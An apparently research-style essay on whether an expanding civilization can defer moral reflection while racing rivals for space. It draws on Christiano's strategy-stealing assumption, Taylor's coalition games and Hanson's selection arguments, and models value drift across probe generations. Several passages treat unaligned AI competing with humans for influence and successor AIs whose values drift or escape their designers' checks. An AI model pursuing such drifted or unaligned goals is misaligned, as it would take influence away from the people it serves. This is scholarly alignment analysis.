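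Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well fail here, because the Eudaimonians can match the Locusts' speed only by burning the galaxies they wanted to use. If they refuse from the start and the Locusts live 10 light years away, a 1% speed handicap confines the Eudaimonians to within 1,000 light years of home.

They would lose much less if they copied the Locusts at first and stopped later, as Shulman recommends. Suppose both sides burn everything out to half the radius of the reachable region, and the Eudaimonians then stop and continue 1% more slowly. By that time they hold half of a front billions of light years across. If the Locusts can refuel only in galaxies they own, they have to cut in from the shared border. To stay ahead of the Eudaimonians while moving sideways, they can turn from the outward direction by at most an angle α, where

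cos α = 1/1.01,

which makes α about 8 degrees. While the frontier doubles its distance from home, the border shifts by tan α × ln 2, or a little under 6 degrees. The Locusts then take about a tenth of the Eudaimonians' half at the outermost edge, and about 6% of it over the whole volume. Together with the eighth that they burned themselves, the Eudaimonians lose less than a fifth of their half.

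This result depends on the Eudaimonians stopping on schedule and being able to hold what they have settled. Carlsmith says the danger depends on the physics of space settlement, which he is not an expert on. One commenter on his talk thought it about 80% likely that space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding resources is much easier than seizing them, and therefore guessed that leaving locust-like agents unchecked would lose about 20% of the value of the future.

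Agents with locust-like values may also never appear. Carlsmith admits that it is "a little cheat-sy" to pick the one value system that favours what everyone else wants to prevent. Shulman pointed out that launching the first probes would take an enormous effort, and few people would support machines that only spread. Probes with a further purpose could offer their backers defence, information, or something else they value. A participant in Wei Dai's discussion also thought strongly locust-like values unlikely. But Carlsmith sees a steady pressure towards such values, because agents that come to want power for its own sake may have an advantage over agents that want it for something else.

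He is also unsure how bad a universe full of Locusts would be. They would need great intelligence to build spacecraft and outwit one another. If any mind that models itself and the world is conscious to some degree, their universe would at least contain a lot of consciousness. He has less hope for joy, beauty or kindness to the weak. He thinks the chance of a terrible outcome is high enough to justify some limits on competition.

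A civilization that copies the Locusts at first must also judge when to stop. The Eudaimonians can compare a galaxy they burn with the galaxies they might gain by burning it, because they know roughly what a galaxy is worth to them. A civilization that has put off deciding what its resources are for would have to guess whether the exchange was worthwhile.

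## Competing without knowing what one wants

A civilization whose probes are as light and fast as anyone's still has to choose which star systems to claim, what to build in them and which risks to take. A rival with a fixed goal can judge each choice by how well it serves that goal. The case for postponing moral reflection depends on a civilization that hasn't decided what it wants being able to choose about as well.

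The best-known argument for this comes from AI safety. Christiano imagined people competing with an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the AI adopts to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain symmetric games can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the same winning strategy. The humans need a plan as good as the one the AI would find, but they don't have to get it by spying on the AI.

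A civilization that postpones moral reflection needs influence it can use for many purposes, because it doesn't yet know what it will conclude. It could gain as much influence as its rival and still fail if that influence was useful only for building monuments.

### Why copying should work

Christiano based the assumption on an argument by Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher. In *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Taylor describes a game in which players each pick an action and then divide a prize. Their shares add up to one and may depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares.

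Suppose 100 equal groups compete for a prize, 99 of them human and one an unaligned AI. If the humans know how the AI picks its action, each human group can pick its own in the same way. By symmetry, each of the 100 groups then expects 1% of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, so the humans together expect 99%. More generally, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least that fraction of the prize.

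The proof doesn't depend on what the players want the prize for, so a civilization without settled values can copy as well as any other. But the guarantee is weaker than it looks. In a simple example, five people each pick red or blue, and everyone who picked the more common colour pays a dollar into a pot for those who picked the less common one. Two allies agree to pick different colours. The other three can do no better than split two and one, in which case three losers pay a total of three dollars to two winners. Together, the allies finish half a dollar ahead and the other three finish half a dollar behind. In shares of a fixed prize, 60% of the players get only 50% of it, which is all that Taylor's theorem guarantees them.

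Taylor also constructs games in which any majority can leave smaller coalitions with almost nothing, for instance by choosing an action at random and rewarding only those who chose the same one. Copying therefore gives a civilization some protection against a rival its own size, but none against a much larger one.

The theorem also requires that the rival's method is known, that the prize has a fixed size, and that an action has the same effect no matter who takes it. Taylor points out that the last condition is a problem in practice because the best way to gain resources depends on location. A civilization beside a black hole can't just repeat what a civilization beside a bright star does. It has to copy how its rival turns circumstances into plans, and Taylor says it isn't obvious how to extract that from the rival's policy.

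### Planning without a destination

Wei Dai raised a related difficulty in his discussions with Christiano. An unaligned AI seeks influence only as a means to its goal. If it wants paperclips, it can start from the finished paperclips and plan backwards to the factories, the mines and the first launch. An AI working for people who haven't decided what they want can't plan backwards in this way, because it has no such end point.

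Christiano answered that his assumption was meant to cover this step: someone with a good plan for shaping the distant future can turn it into a plan for gaining flexible influence. An AI that understood nothing about its users could still look for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals, and it should do at least that well. If the users expected other agents' resources to prove more valuable than their own, their AI would do better, in their view, by gathering the same resources as the others.

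Dai replied with an example from chess. A person playing a superhuman opponent may see the opponent taking better positions but be unable to do the same. The only remedy is to hand every move to an AI that plays directly to win. He also doubted that users would recognize all the resources that matter, which might include a strategic location, a reputation, or a technology that takes decades to develop.

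Dai and Christiano disagreed partly about how broad the AI's instructions would be. Christiano had in mind something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai quoted Christiano's earlier writings, in which the AI learns much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow aims to show the AI was safe and on broad ones to show it could compete. Christiano said that the narrow examples described a step in training, and that the AI people finally used would judge resources using everything unaligned AIs knew about them.

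In chess, though, the person knows that the aim is checkmate. An undecided civilization can come close to this by telling its AI to claim and hold as many systems as possible, a goal the AI can plan backwards from. The instruction works well as long as all systems are about equally useful for whatever the civilization eventually decides, but it fails when the AI has to choose between different kinds of resources.

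How often such choices arise depends on how much the means to different goals overlap. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studies this with decision trees, which map an agent's possible choices and the chance events that follow them. He represents ignorance about what the agent wants by assigning values to the final outcomes at random, favouring none in advance. Something counts as a convergent instrumental goal if, roughly, the agent would have reason to pursue it under most of the resulting sets of goals.

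Other philosophers had questioned whether power is a convergent goal, meaning one that is useful for almost any final goal. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that it is, but he also proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all of an agent's options. In many situations, nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing what the power is for. Convergence is a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

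Tarsney is asking what an observer could predict about an AI, but an agent that doesn't know its own goals faces much the same problem. Christiano's advice is clear when the agent must choose between holding a galaxy and losing it, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with the galaxy. It may not help the agent choose between two galaxies. An undecided civilization does know more about itself than Tarsney's observer knows about the AI. It may be torn between happy people and untouched stars, but it can be fairly sure it doesn't want paperclips. It therefore needs only options that serve a handful of plausible goals.

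### Bright stars or cold clouds

Suppose two civilizations, A and B, can each claim ten more sites before a region fills up. Bright stars supply energy now, while cold gas clouds are good stores of fuel for later. Saving fuel can be worthwhile because the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, and space cools as it expands. If a civilization waits until the background temperature has halved, which in the far future will take about 12 billion years, the same fuel can in principle support twice as much computation.

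A civilization that wants to create happy lives as soon as possible should therefore take the stars. One that wants the most total thought, whenever it happens, should take the clouds. A knows it wants the clouds, but B doesn't yet know what it wants.

Under Christiano's rule, B should burn fuel only to gain something more valuable, because B can burn stored fuel later but can't recover it once burned. The rule doesn't determine which sites B should claim. A star burns whether or not anyone has a use for its light, and a cloud is a poor source of energy in the near future.

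If B copies A and takes ten clouds, it holds exactly half of all the claimed sites. Let p be the probability that B will turn out to want clouds, and let m be the value of the wrong kind of site as a fraction of the right kind. On average, copying A then preserves

p + (1 − p)m

of the value that B could have secured by knowing its own values in advance. If p is one half and m is one fifth, B keeps 60%. Claiming five sites of each kind also keeps 60%, and B no longer risks ending up with nothing but the wrong kind.

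Taylor proposed a better form of copying in an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*. In her example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and each solar panel works with only one colour. If 60% of the panels people buy are for green light, an AI whose user has no opinion should buy 60% green panels and 40% blue ones. The user then produces the same share of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns. Taylor suggests doing the same with preferences about which times matter and which parts of the universe are best to settle.

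This works for solar panels because the market already contains bets on both colours. B has only one rival, which has made only one bet, so copying it leaves B without any stars. If B instead had many rivals who claimed six clouds for every four stars, it could take the same mix and keep its share of both. If it later found that it wanted only stars, it might be able to trade its clouds to someone who wanted them. But trading could not recover the starlight B had failed to use while deciding what it wanted.

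These losses reduce q, the fraction of the value of well-considered use that survives postponing reflection. For the two civilizations a thousand light years apart that reflect for a thousand years, expanding first is better if q is more than one half. It is therefore better at a q of 60%, but if some other flaw in the plan destroyed a sixth of the remaining value, the two options would be equally good.

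### The published list of failures

Christiano's post lists eleven ways the assumption might fail. AI systems may be hard to align, institutions may be hard to align for similar reasons, and values may drift over generations. People are fragile, persuasion can damage their judgement, and some values may be easier to argue for than others. Some agents may benefit from threats or from recklessness, and those with simple goals may find it easier to act together. Agents might also exert influence through simulated worlds, where the usual reasoning may not apply. Finally, people care about things other than long-run influence.

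Some readers thought the list of failures was long enough to show that the assumption is false. Dai suggested treating the assumption as a goal, so that people would work on making it true, though he said this makes sense only if making it true isn't too hard. Christiano said he had meant it as something to assume within an argument, but he agreed that the goal needed its own name. Four of the failures are particularly serious for a civilization that hasn't decided what it wants.

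AI systems and institutions are easier to build when the goals they pursue are easy to check. A civilization that wants monuments can count them and correct any AI that builds too few. An undecided civilization wants whatever it will later be glad to have, and it can't check that until it has finished reflecting. If it counted the star systems it holds instead, its AIs would neglect anything missing from the count, including the reputation and the slow technologies that Dai mentioned.

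Simple goals also make it easier to cooperate. Two groups of monument builders can agree on any plan that leads to more monuments. If some people in a civilization want to fill the stars and others want to leave most of them alone, each side may block a plan that would strengthen the other. They can avoid much of this by agreeing before launch how to divide whatever resources the probes capture, so that both sides gain from a faster expansion. That agreement has to be reliable even though the two sides disagree about values.

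An undecided civilization also has to keep its deliberators alive. The monument civilization's probes can carry on building if its founders die, but if the deliberators die, their probes may hold half a galaxy with no good way to learn what to do with it. Feeding and housing ten billion people at ten kilowatts each would take less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Protecting them is harder, because an enemy could attack them through disease, hunger or the air they breathe, while a rival that consists only of machines has no such weakness. Records and digital copies of the deliberators would help, provided the civilization trusts a copy to reach conclusions on its behalf.

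Taylor's game assumes that the prize has a fixed size. Every share that one player loses goes to another, so nobody can gain by destroying part of the prize. Threats break this assumption, because a real rival could threaten to destroy something unless it gets better terms. A civilization that takes several moral views seriously has something to lose under each of them, such as its people, its untouched planets or its chance of a long future. A rival that cares only about monuments is open to far fewer threats. The undecided civilization also struggles to decide how much to concede, because it doesn't know how much the threatened things are worth to it. This uncertainty might occasionally protect it, since a blackmailer also has to guess how much it would concede.

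The last item on the list is that people care about other things. Christiano argued that people who put less weight on the long term than the average competitor would make up a smaller share of those who shape it, but that their share would fall only once. If two civilizations start out equal and one spends half its resources on present comforts, it enters the race with a third of the combined total, and it should keep that third if it copies its rival from then on. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could lose much of the future's potential value, if people would later wish they had cared more about the long term. Christiano said that he too worried about people neglecting the long term, and particularly that some might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which would be worse than dropping out of the competition.

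### What moral caution costs

Joe Carlsmith adds that agents may gain an advantage by being less reflective or less cautious, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. Suppose the most competitive strategy causes a great deal of suffering. One agent goes ahead without considering whether this is wrong, though it might have been horrified if it had. A more reflective agent has to examine the strategy first, and may then have to give it up.

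Carlsmith worries more broadly that the most competitive strategies may involve exploitation or tyranny. People sometimes reply that liberal societies have done well against their rivals, but Carlsmith thinks a hundred years of history is too small a sample of possible political arrangements. He concedes that a bad agent could have moral constraints too, in which case the good agent's constraints would not put it at a disadvantage.

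An expanding civilization therefore can't postpone all of its reflection. It needs interim answers, in time to act on them, about which resources are worth having and which methods it would later regret. How much it loses by pausing to think depends heavily on when it pauses. Suppose its probes travel at half the speed of light and move ten light years at a time, so each hop takes 20 years, and a rival with equally fast probes lives ten light years away. If the civilization spends one extra day on moral questions before its first launch, it loses about one part in 7,300 of its half of the resources, however far the race goes.

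If every probe instead waits a day after landing before it sends out the next generation, the frontier slows by about the same fraction, one part in 7,300. This delay builds up with distance, so by the formula for a speed penalty, the rival takes everything beyond about 73,000 light years, less than the width of our galaxy. With hops of a million light years, the same one-day pause would matter much less, and the civilization would keep some territory out to about 7 billion light years. A pause adds no delay if the probe can think while its factories are still being built.

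The civilization would therefore lose much less by examining likely strategies at home and sending the probes out with rules. Rules made in advance will miss some cases, but a probe can often handle these without stopping to think. If it finds something that might be alive, it can leave that system alone and continue expanding from the next one. If this happened in one system in a thousand, the civilization would give up about a thousandth of its territory and hardly any speed.

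A rule puts its followers at a large disadvantage when it forbids something that would make the whole expansion faster. Suppose the rival designs its probes by running enormous numbers of simulated minds, which may or may not suffer, and is ready a year earlier as a result. A neighbour ten light years away that refuses to do the same loses 5% of its half. If the practice also makes the rival's probes permanently 1% faster, refusing is ruinous, like any other 1% speed handicap at that distance.

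For a civilization that is willing to weigh such an act against its benefits, a rough calculation shows how much it needs to know. Let g be what it gains if the act turns out to be acceptable, h what it loses on balance if it later condemns the act, and r the probability that it will condemn it. The act is worth the risk only if (1 − r)g is greater than rh, which means that

r < g/(g + h).

If g is 5% of what the civilization stands to win and h is 50%, r has to be below about 9%. The civilization can apply this test without a theory of consciousness, because it only has to judge whether the chance that it is causing terrible suffering is above or below one in eleven. A fairly short investigation might be enough for that.

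Under the same formula, the civilization accepts more moral risk as the race becomes closer. If refusing would halve what it could win, g equals h, and it would accept an almost even chance of later condemning what it had done. A civilization can avoid this by absolutely forbidding some acts, but it has to choose them before it has finished reflecting, and it may lose most of its territory to a rival that never considered the question.

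## Keeping values intact through many successors

When an expansion race ends, the founders' distant successors will hold the territory, and they will reflect on moral questions only if they still want to. They may not want to if Hanson is right, in *This is the Dream Time*, that values unsuited to competition can flourish only in a brief, rich period like the present.

Income per person has risen lately because economies have grown faster than populations. If income per person doubled just once a century, it would rise by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Economic growth must therefore slow eventually. Population can then catch up, because groups that want many children outgrow the rest. A group that starts as a thousandth of the population and grows 1% a year faster than everyone else becomes the majority in about 700 years. Hanson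 concludes that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence, though he expects them to be basically happy.

Wealth protects people from the consequences of their mistakes. A rich person can believe wild falsehoods, or have far fewer children than she could afford, and still live a long and comfortable life. Near subsistence, people with such habits leave fewer descendants, so the habits die out. The wish to stop competing and think about ethics may depend on wealth in the same way.

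Hanson makes an exception for a future with strong central controls. A commenter thought such controls likely, since people in charge tend to restrict reproduction where it causes them problems. Selection also acts against a value only to the extent that the value puts its holders at a disadvantage. A lineage that has few children loses most of its possible descendants, whereas on Shulman's figures an intention to reflect after the race is almost no disadvantage while the race lasts. Selection against the intention itself would therefore be weak. But the civilization also has to protect that intention from errors and careless redesign, which may put it at a much greater disadvantage.

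### What selection favours

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models a population that grows until its environment can support no more people. People's preferences about work, saving and consumption affect how many descendants they leave. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness given the available resources.

The people who survive this process act as if they were maximizing the wellbeing per head of their own and all later generations, with no discount for the later ones. This leads them to save at what economists call the golden rule rate, which allows the highest steady level of consumption. It lies between saving nothing, which lets tools and buildings decay, and saving everything, which leaves nothing to eat. In a textbook economy where output grows with the cube root of capital, the golden rule rate is a third of income.

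Real people don't fit the model very well. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) notes that savings in rich Western countries are well below the golden rule rate, and suggests that other factors, such as risks that hit everyone at once, may explain the gap. Slow adaptation may also contribute. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) traces people's attitudes to time and risk back to hunting and gathering. If preferences can persist that long after conditions change, a civilization might also keep its founders' values for some time in a race that doesn't favour them.

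Hanson had applied this research to our descendants in *Evolved Preferences* (1997). He expects selection in sexual species to favour valuing the next generation's gains at about half of one's own, because a child carries only half of each parent's genes. An agent that makes complete copies of itself has no such reason to discount the future. Drawing also on work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, Hanson predicts that our descendants will be very patient and risk-averse, with accurate beliefs.

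Such patience would help with a plan that requires agents to wait billions of years. But the agents in these models are patient because patience brings them more descendants or more wealth, and nothing in the models would make them interested in moral reflection.

Selection also needs differences to act on. If all of a civilization's probes carry identical instructions, none can outcompete the others by having different values. Selection could still act between the civilization and its rivals, but the civilization's values could not change from within.

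### Copies that correct one another

Computers can copy information almost perfectly, and they can compare copies to find the remaining errors. Suppose each probe carries several copies of its instructions, and each copy independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted in each generation. The probe follows the majority and repairs any copy that disagrees. With three copies, the majority can be wrong only if at least two fail together. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about

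3 × 0.001² = 0.000003,

or 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three must fail together, which can happen in ten ways. The chance is then about 10 × 0.001³, or once in 100 million.

If probes travel ten light years at a time, they need about 1.65 billion successive landings to reach the event horizon. The table shows how likely a line of probes is to lose its instructions along the way.

| Copies | Failure in one generation | Failure within 10,000 generations | Failure within 1.65 billion generations |
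|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 3% | Almost certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | Almost certain |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | Negligible | 6% |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10 trillion | Negligible | 0.02% |

Each extra pair of copies makes failure roughly 300 times less likely, so a civilization can make this kind of error almost as unlikely as it wants by adding copies.

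Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI as capable as people would let institutions pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years. An institution could store its goals digitally and, if an AI drifted from them, restart that AI from an earlier state. A reader named Trammell asked how much extra storage would be needed to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data intact for a billion years.

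Finnveden started from a reported error rate for ordinary computer memory of 1.5 flips per 100 billion bits per day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit would have only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. Storing each bit three times, with a daily majority vote, would still leave about a million errors in the petabyte. Storing each bit five times would give the whole petabyte a 99.99% chance of surviving. Finnveden also wanted five such stores in different places in case of accidents, for a total of 25 times the original storage.

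Trammell wondered whether a civilization that used 96% of its storage for backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden agreed that backing up everything would be a serious burden, but thought that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would require few resources. A probe's instructions are also a small file. If each probe carried 25 copies, Shulman's speed penalty would rise from one trillionth to 25 trillionths. With a rival ten light years away, the civilization would lose 2.5% of its half at 10 billion light years, instead of 0.1%.

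Finnveden added that rivals with no interest in their founders' values might need much the same protection. Random errors could split a civilization into squabbling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer, so even these rivals would have a reason to prevent such errors.

The strongest claims in *AGI and Lock-In* concern an institution with uncontested military and economic power. It could spread its records and agents so widely that only a global disaster would destroy them all, and it could watch everyone able to threaten it. The paper lists exceptions, including meeting an alien civilization that is already more powerful. In an expansion race, neither side has uncontested power, so each may have to keep changing its technology to match the other's. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history, partly because societies could soon become stable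 for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls this stability a weak point of his case.

### New designs and shared flaws

Majority voting works because all the copies should be identical. If a rival invents a much faster kind of mind and the civilization has to adopt it, the new mind has no original to match bit for bit. The engineers could transfer the old file of values perfectly, but the new mind might interpret it differently. There may not even be a separate file to transfer, because people's values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and the values of advanced AI systems may be too.

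The old probes can test a new design, but the tests give only limited assurance. To be 95% confident that the design misbehaves in fewer than one situation in a million, they would have to see it behave well in about three million situations, drawn at random from those it will face. Nobody can draw that sample, because the design will face those situations over the next ten billion years.

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI that modifies itself a billion times without proving each change correct is practically certain to go wrong, because every change could fail. To have even odds of avoiding failure, it would need a failure rate below one in 1.4 billion per change. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that does prove its changes correct at least has some chance.

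Tomasik doubts that such proofs will be available. He thinks the most plausible advanced AI systems will learn in messy ways that are often impossible to interpret, and suspects that the more freely a system can learn, the harder it is to prove things about it. An AI with rivals may also have to improve itself quickly, even if this makes it less likely to preserve its goals.

Copies of the same design can also fail together. Suppose that one corruption in a hundred comes from a flaw they all share, such as a weakness for a certain kind of bad argument. Each generation then has a one-in-100,000 chance of a failure that voting among the copies can't catch. Over 10,000 generations, the chance of at least one such failure is about 10%, however many copies the probe carries.

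In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, Wei Dai described a civilization that has permanently committed itself to maximizing pleasure. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new arrangement of matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but reviewers miss the error because of a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in the civilization, and they approve the new arrangement. The official goal hasn't changed, yet the civilization now uses its resources for something else. It could have prevented this by fixing the exact arrangement of matter from the start, but it might have chosen a poor one.

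### The price of checking successors

Careful checking reduces these risks, but it takes time and resources, and a rival may skip it. One essayist builds on this to make a case that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely. The case has three parts, which are an argument, an objection and a reply to that objection.

The argument is that agents with some values gain resources more easily than agents with others. Those who prize hard work, for instance, may do better than those who prize pleasure. The counter-argument, which Shulman makes for the Eudaimonians, is that sufficiently sophisticated pleasure-lovers will work just as hard now and enjoy the results later. The reply is that pleasure-lovers must also ensure that their successors still want pleasure. Agents who are content with any powerful successor can skip that work and experiment more boldly with new designs.

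The same difference can arise without any redesign. People who fear that new experiences will change their values may avoid learning things that would make them more powerful. A civilization that doesn't trust its own copies may send out fewer of them. The essayist points out that several countries lost control of their colonies, but some of those colonies became very influential and so extended the founding countries' influence.

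The essayist defines an autopoietic agent as one whose actions can be expected to increase the number and influence of agents similar to itself. The most effective of these agents will control the future almost by definition. An agent that checks its successors too strictly grows slowly, but with too little checking its descendants soon stop resembling it. Selection should therefore favour some level of stability in between, which may be well below the maximum.

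Even a small checking cost builds up over many redesigns. Suppose two lineages start out equal and would grow equally fast, but each round of checking leaves the careful one smaller by a fraction s than it would have been. After n redesigns, the ratio of its resources to the careless lineage's is

(1 − s)^n ≈ e^(−sn).

If s is 0.001, the ratio is 0.37 after 1,000 redesigns, and the careful lineage holds 27% of the combined resources. After 10,000 redesigns, the ratio is 0.00005, and the careful lineage holds about one part in 22,000.

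The founders wouldn't necessarily gain by skipping the checks, though. If each unchecked redesign has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing their values, a lineage that skips the checks has a 37% chance of still holding them after 1,000 redesigns and a 0.005% chance after 10,000. Roughly, the founders should check each redesign whenever the fraction of their share they lose by checking is smaller than the risk it removes. But even then, their share shrinks, and most of the territory goes to agents who never checked.

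The best level of checking may be below the maximum. Suppose that checking reduces growth by 0.01% per redesign and leaves a 0.01% chance of losing the values, and that giving up ten times as much growth makes errors ten times rarer. The combined loss is 0.02% per redesign. Checking ten times more strictly reduces growth by 0.1% and leaves a 0.001% risk, while checking ten times less strictly reduces growth by 0.001% and leaves a 0.1% risk. Either change raises the combined loss to about 0.1%.

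Values can also lose influence when no individual agent's values change. In a passage Tomasik quotes, Hanson says it may be possible to build competitive AI systems whose values are kept in small modules, stored redundantly and protected from changes elsewhere. He expects the values of such systems to drift much less than people's do. But as some of these systems gain influence over others, the overall mix of values would still change.

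The essayist thinks there is at least a 30% chance that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely, and guesses that a future run by the products of that competition would be about a tenth as good as one in which people remain in control. If we use that tenth as q, the fraction of value that survives postponing reflection, then expanding first is worthwhile only if a civilization would lose more than nine tenths of its share by waiting.

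### How many redesigns a race needs

A commenter on the essay doubted that checking successors would continue to require a lot of resources. A civilization able to take stars apart could check a successor using perhaps one joule of energy. Because a disloyal successor could do enormous damage, even a very thorough check would be worthwhile. Learning how to transfer values to a new design might take a lot of work, but the civilization would have to do most of it only once.

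The essayist replied that checking minds may get harder as they grow more powerful. A superintelligent AI could almost certainly learn in five minutes how to check a mind of human ability, but it might need far longer to learn how to check another superintelligence. New designs could keep requiring new ideas about how to check them.

If the commenter is right, the careful lineage does far better. Suppose the first check reduces growth by 0.1%, the second by half as much as the first, the third by a third as much as the first, and so on. Then 10,000 checks reduce the lineage's resources by about 1%. If every check reduces growth by 0.1%, the same 10,000 checks reduce its resources by more than 99.99%.

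The civilization may also need few redesigns. In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson himself expects our distant descendants to know nearly everything worth knowing and to make important discoveries only rarely. Once technology matures, probes can copy the best design instead of looking for a better one, and majority voting can protect their values again. The race could then involve 1.65 billion landings but only a few hundred redesigns, most of them before launch or soon afterwards, while the founders are still close enough to help check them. If each redesign sets the careful lineage back by 0.1%, it would still have 74% as much as its careless rival after 300 redesigns.

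The essayist expects the pressure against keeping values stable to be strongest near unclaimed resources and unexplored ideas, since reckless agents have the most to gain there and checking a successor is hardest in unfamiliar conditions. A frontier in space always has unclaimed resources beyond it, but they may be familiar. A probe that has settled a thousand dim red stars will find few surprises at the next one. How long the pressure stays strong therefore depends largely on whether rivals can keep inventing new kinds of minds and machines long after they have understood the physical environment.

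Suppose a rival ten light years away makes its probes 0.1% faster. A civilization that never adopts the improvement loses everything beyond 10,000 light years, but one that adopts it late loses very little. If it spends a year checking the new design while still launching its old probes at nearly the speed of light, its frontier falls behind by about a thousandth of a light year, and it loses about a ten-thousandth of its half. If it stopped all launches for that year, it would lose a tenth of its half.

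Checking is therefore practical if it can happen during expansion and the approved designs can reach the factories at the frontier. Getting designs there may be difficult when probes travel at nearly the speed of light, because a message from home takes a very long time to catch up with them. The factories might have to do the checking themselves.

### Telling drift from a change of mind

A civilization that postpones moral reflection needs its successors to be able to change their minds, but the safeguards that prevent their values from drifting may prevent this too. A civilization that only wants to build monuments doesn't have this problem. Any change in its probes' goals is an error, so stricter safeguards are better if it has the resources for them.

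Five copies of a mind might deliberate at a distant star and settle disagreements by majority vote. If one of them studies a new argument and concludes that most stars should be left alone, the other four will restore it to its earlier state. That is the right response if radiation has damaged its memory, but a serious mistake if the argument is good. Restarting an AI from an old backup has the same drawback, because it erases what the AI has learned along with any drift in its values.

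The copies could listen to the argument before voting, but then they might accept a bad one, as in Wei Dai's example. Suppose they consider 100 proposed changes, of which 10 are improvements and 90 are mistakes. A strict panel that accepts half of the improvements and 1% of the mistakes makes five good changes and about one bad one. A lenient panel that accepts 90% of the improvements and 10% of the mistakes makes nine of each. The civilization couldn't measure these rates, because it would first have to know which moral changes are improvements. Comparing copies can recover what a damaged file used to contain, but it can't settle an open moral question, because no existing copy contains the right answer.

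Asking what the founders would have approved of doesn't settle the matter either. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks the average person 1,000 or even 50 years ago would have considered people like him hopelessly immoral, for reasons such as not going to church. Few people today would accept such judgements as binding.

A change in values might count as drift if the founders would reject the new values, or only if they would reject the way people came to hold them. A medieval peasant might have rejected religious tolerance but agreed that people may change their minds after hearing both sides of a question. The founders could approve some ways of changing values, such as open debate and long experience, and forbid others, such as tampering with a mind's memory. Their successors could then reach conclusions the founders would have found shocking. But bad arguments can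 also spread through open debate, and later generations may have good reasons to revise the list of approved methods.

Finnveden suggested that civilizations that want to keep thinking about their values could repeat the thinking under varied conditions and have many different people and AI systems review the arguments. He guessed that a competent, open-minded civilization with plenty of time would probably reach the right answers where they exist. He was more pessimistic about people strongly attached to their current views.

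Having different groups think separately makes it less likely that they all share the same flaw, but it also creates variation for selection to act on. If one group decides that expansion matters more than reflection and the others don't, that group may end up with most of the territory. Identical groups would avoid this problem but share the same blind spots. The civilization could let its groups disagree but give none of them control over the probes, though it would then have to ensure that whoever does control the probes stays loyal.

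A civilization that defers reflection could also forbid moral change until the race is over. Finnveden described an extreme version in which most AI systems do narrow jobs, a few develop technology, and none do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He thought this seemed like a bad idea. Wei Dai doubted that technology could advance without philosophy, since people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely.

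Checking whether a redesigned successor shares the founders' values can raise moral questions the founders never considered. Suppose their instructions protect "people", and the new design is a mind that can split into a thousand parts and merge again a day later. Before the civilization can judge the successor's values, someone has to decide whether it counts as one person, a thousand people or none, and any answer adds something to the founders' values. The civilization could store copies of the founders and wake them after the race with their original values intact. But by then its probes might have acted on their own answer for billions of years, and the founders would have to decide whether that answer was a reasonable interpretation or drift.

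## Protecting deliberation from competition, and whether protection improves it

A civilization could stay committed to reflection through every generation of the race and still reach conclusions that the race had distorted. In 2021 Christiano proposed to prevent this by decoupling deliberation from competition. His example is two people, Alice and Bob, who compete for influence while they still have to work out what they want and settle their disagreements. To apply this to the undecided civilization, suppose that Alice leans towards filling the stars with happy people and Bob towards leaving most stars alone.

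Christiano wants to separate deliberation from competition because each changes the people who take part. Competition pushes people to become good at winning, rely on whichever AI is available first, and adopt whatever ideas spread best. Deliberation pushes them to become the people they want to be, rely on an AI only when they trust its judgement more than their own, and hold views they really believe.

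### Pausing, postponing or delegating

Alice and Bob could pause the competition until they have finished thinking. Christiano treats this as a special case of decoupling, but a very demanding one. They would have to halt both the fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later, because otherwise Alice could spend a ceasefire building factories that would win her the next war. A pause would also help some people and hurt others, since a ban on fighting hurts whoever has the better army most. Christiano doesn't rule out a pause, but he thinks it is uncertain and far enough off that people probably need something else in the meantime.

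Alice and Bob could instead compete now and deliberate afterwards. This is the simplest form of deferred reflection, and Christiano thinks that without AI it can protect deliberation only to a limited extent, because Alice and Bob will be different people after competing for many years. Suppose Bob spends forty years fighting Alice for asteroids. He promotes the assistants who win, learns to search everything she says for a weakness, and gets used to thinking of an unclaimed star as one that Alice might take. When he finally decides whether stars should be left alone, he may be sincere, but these habits will affect his answer. Leaving the question to his children doesn't help much if they grew up in the same contest.

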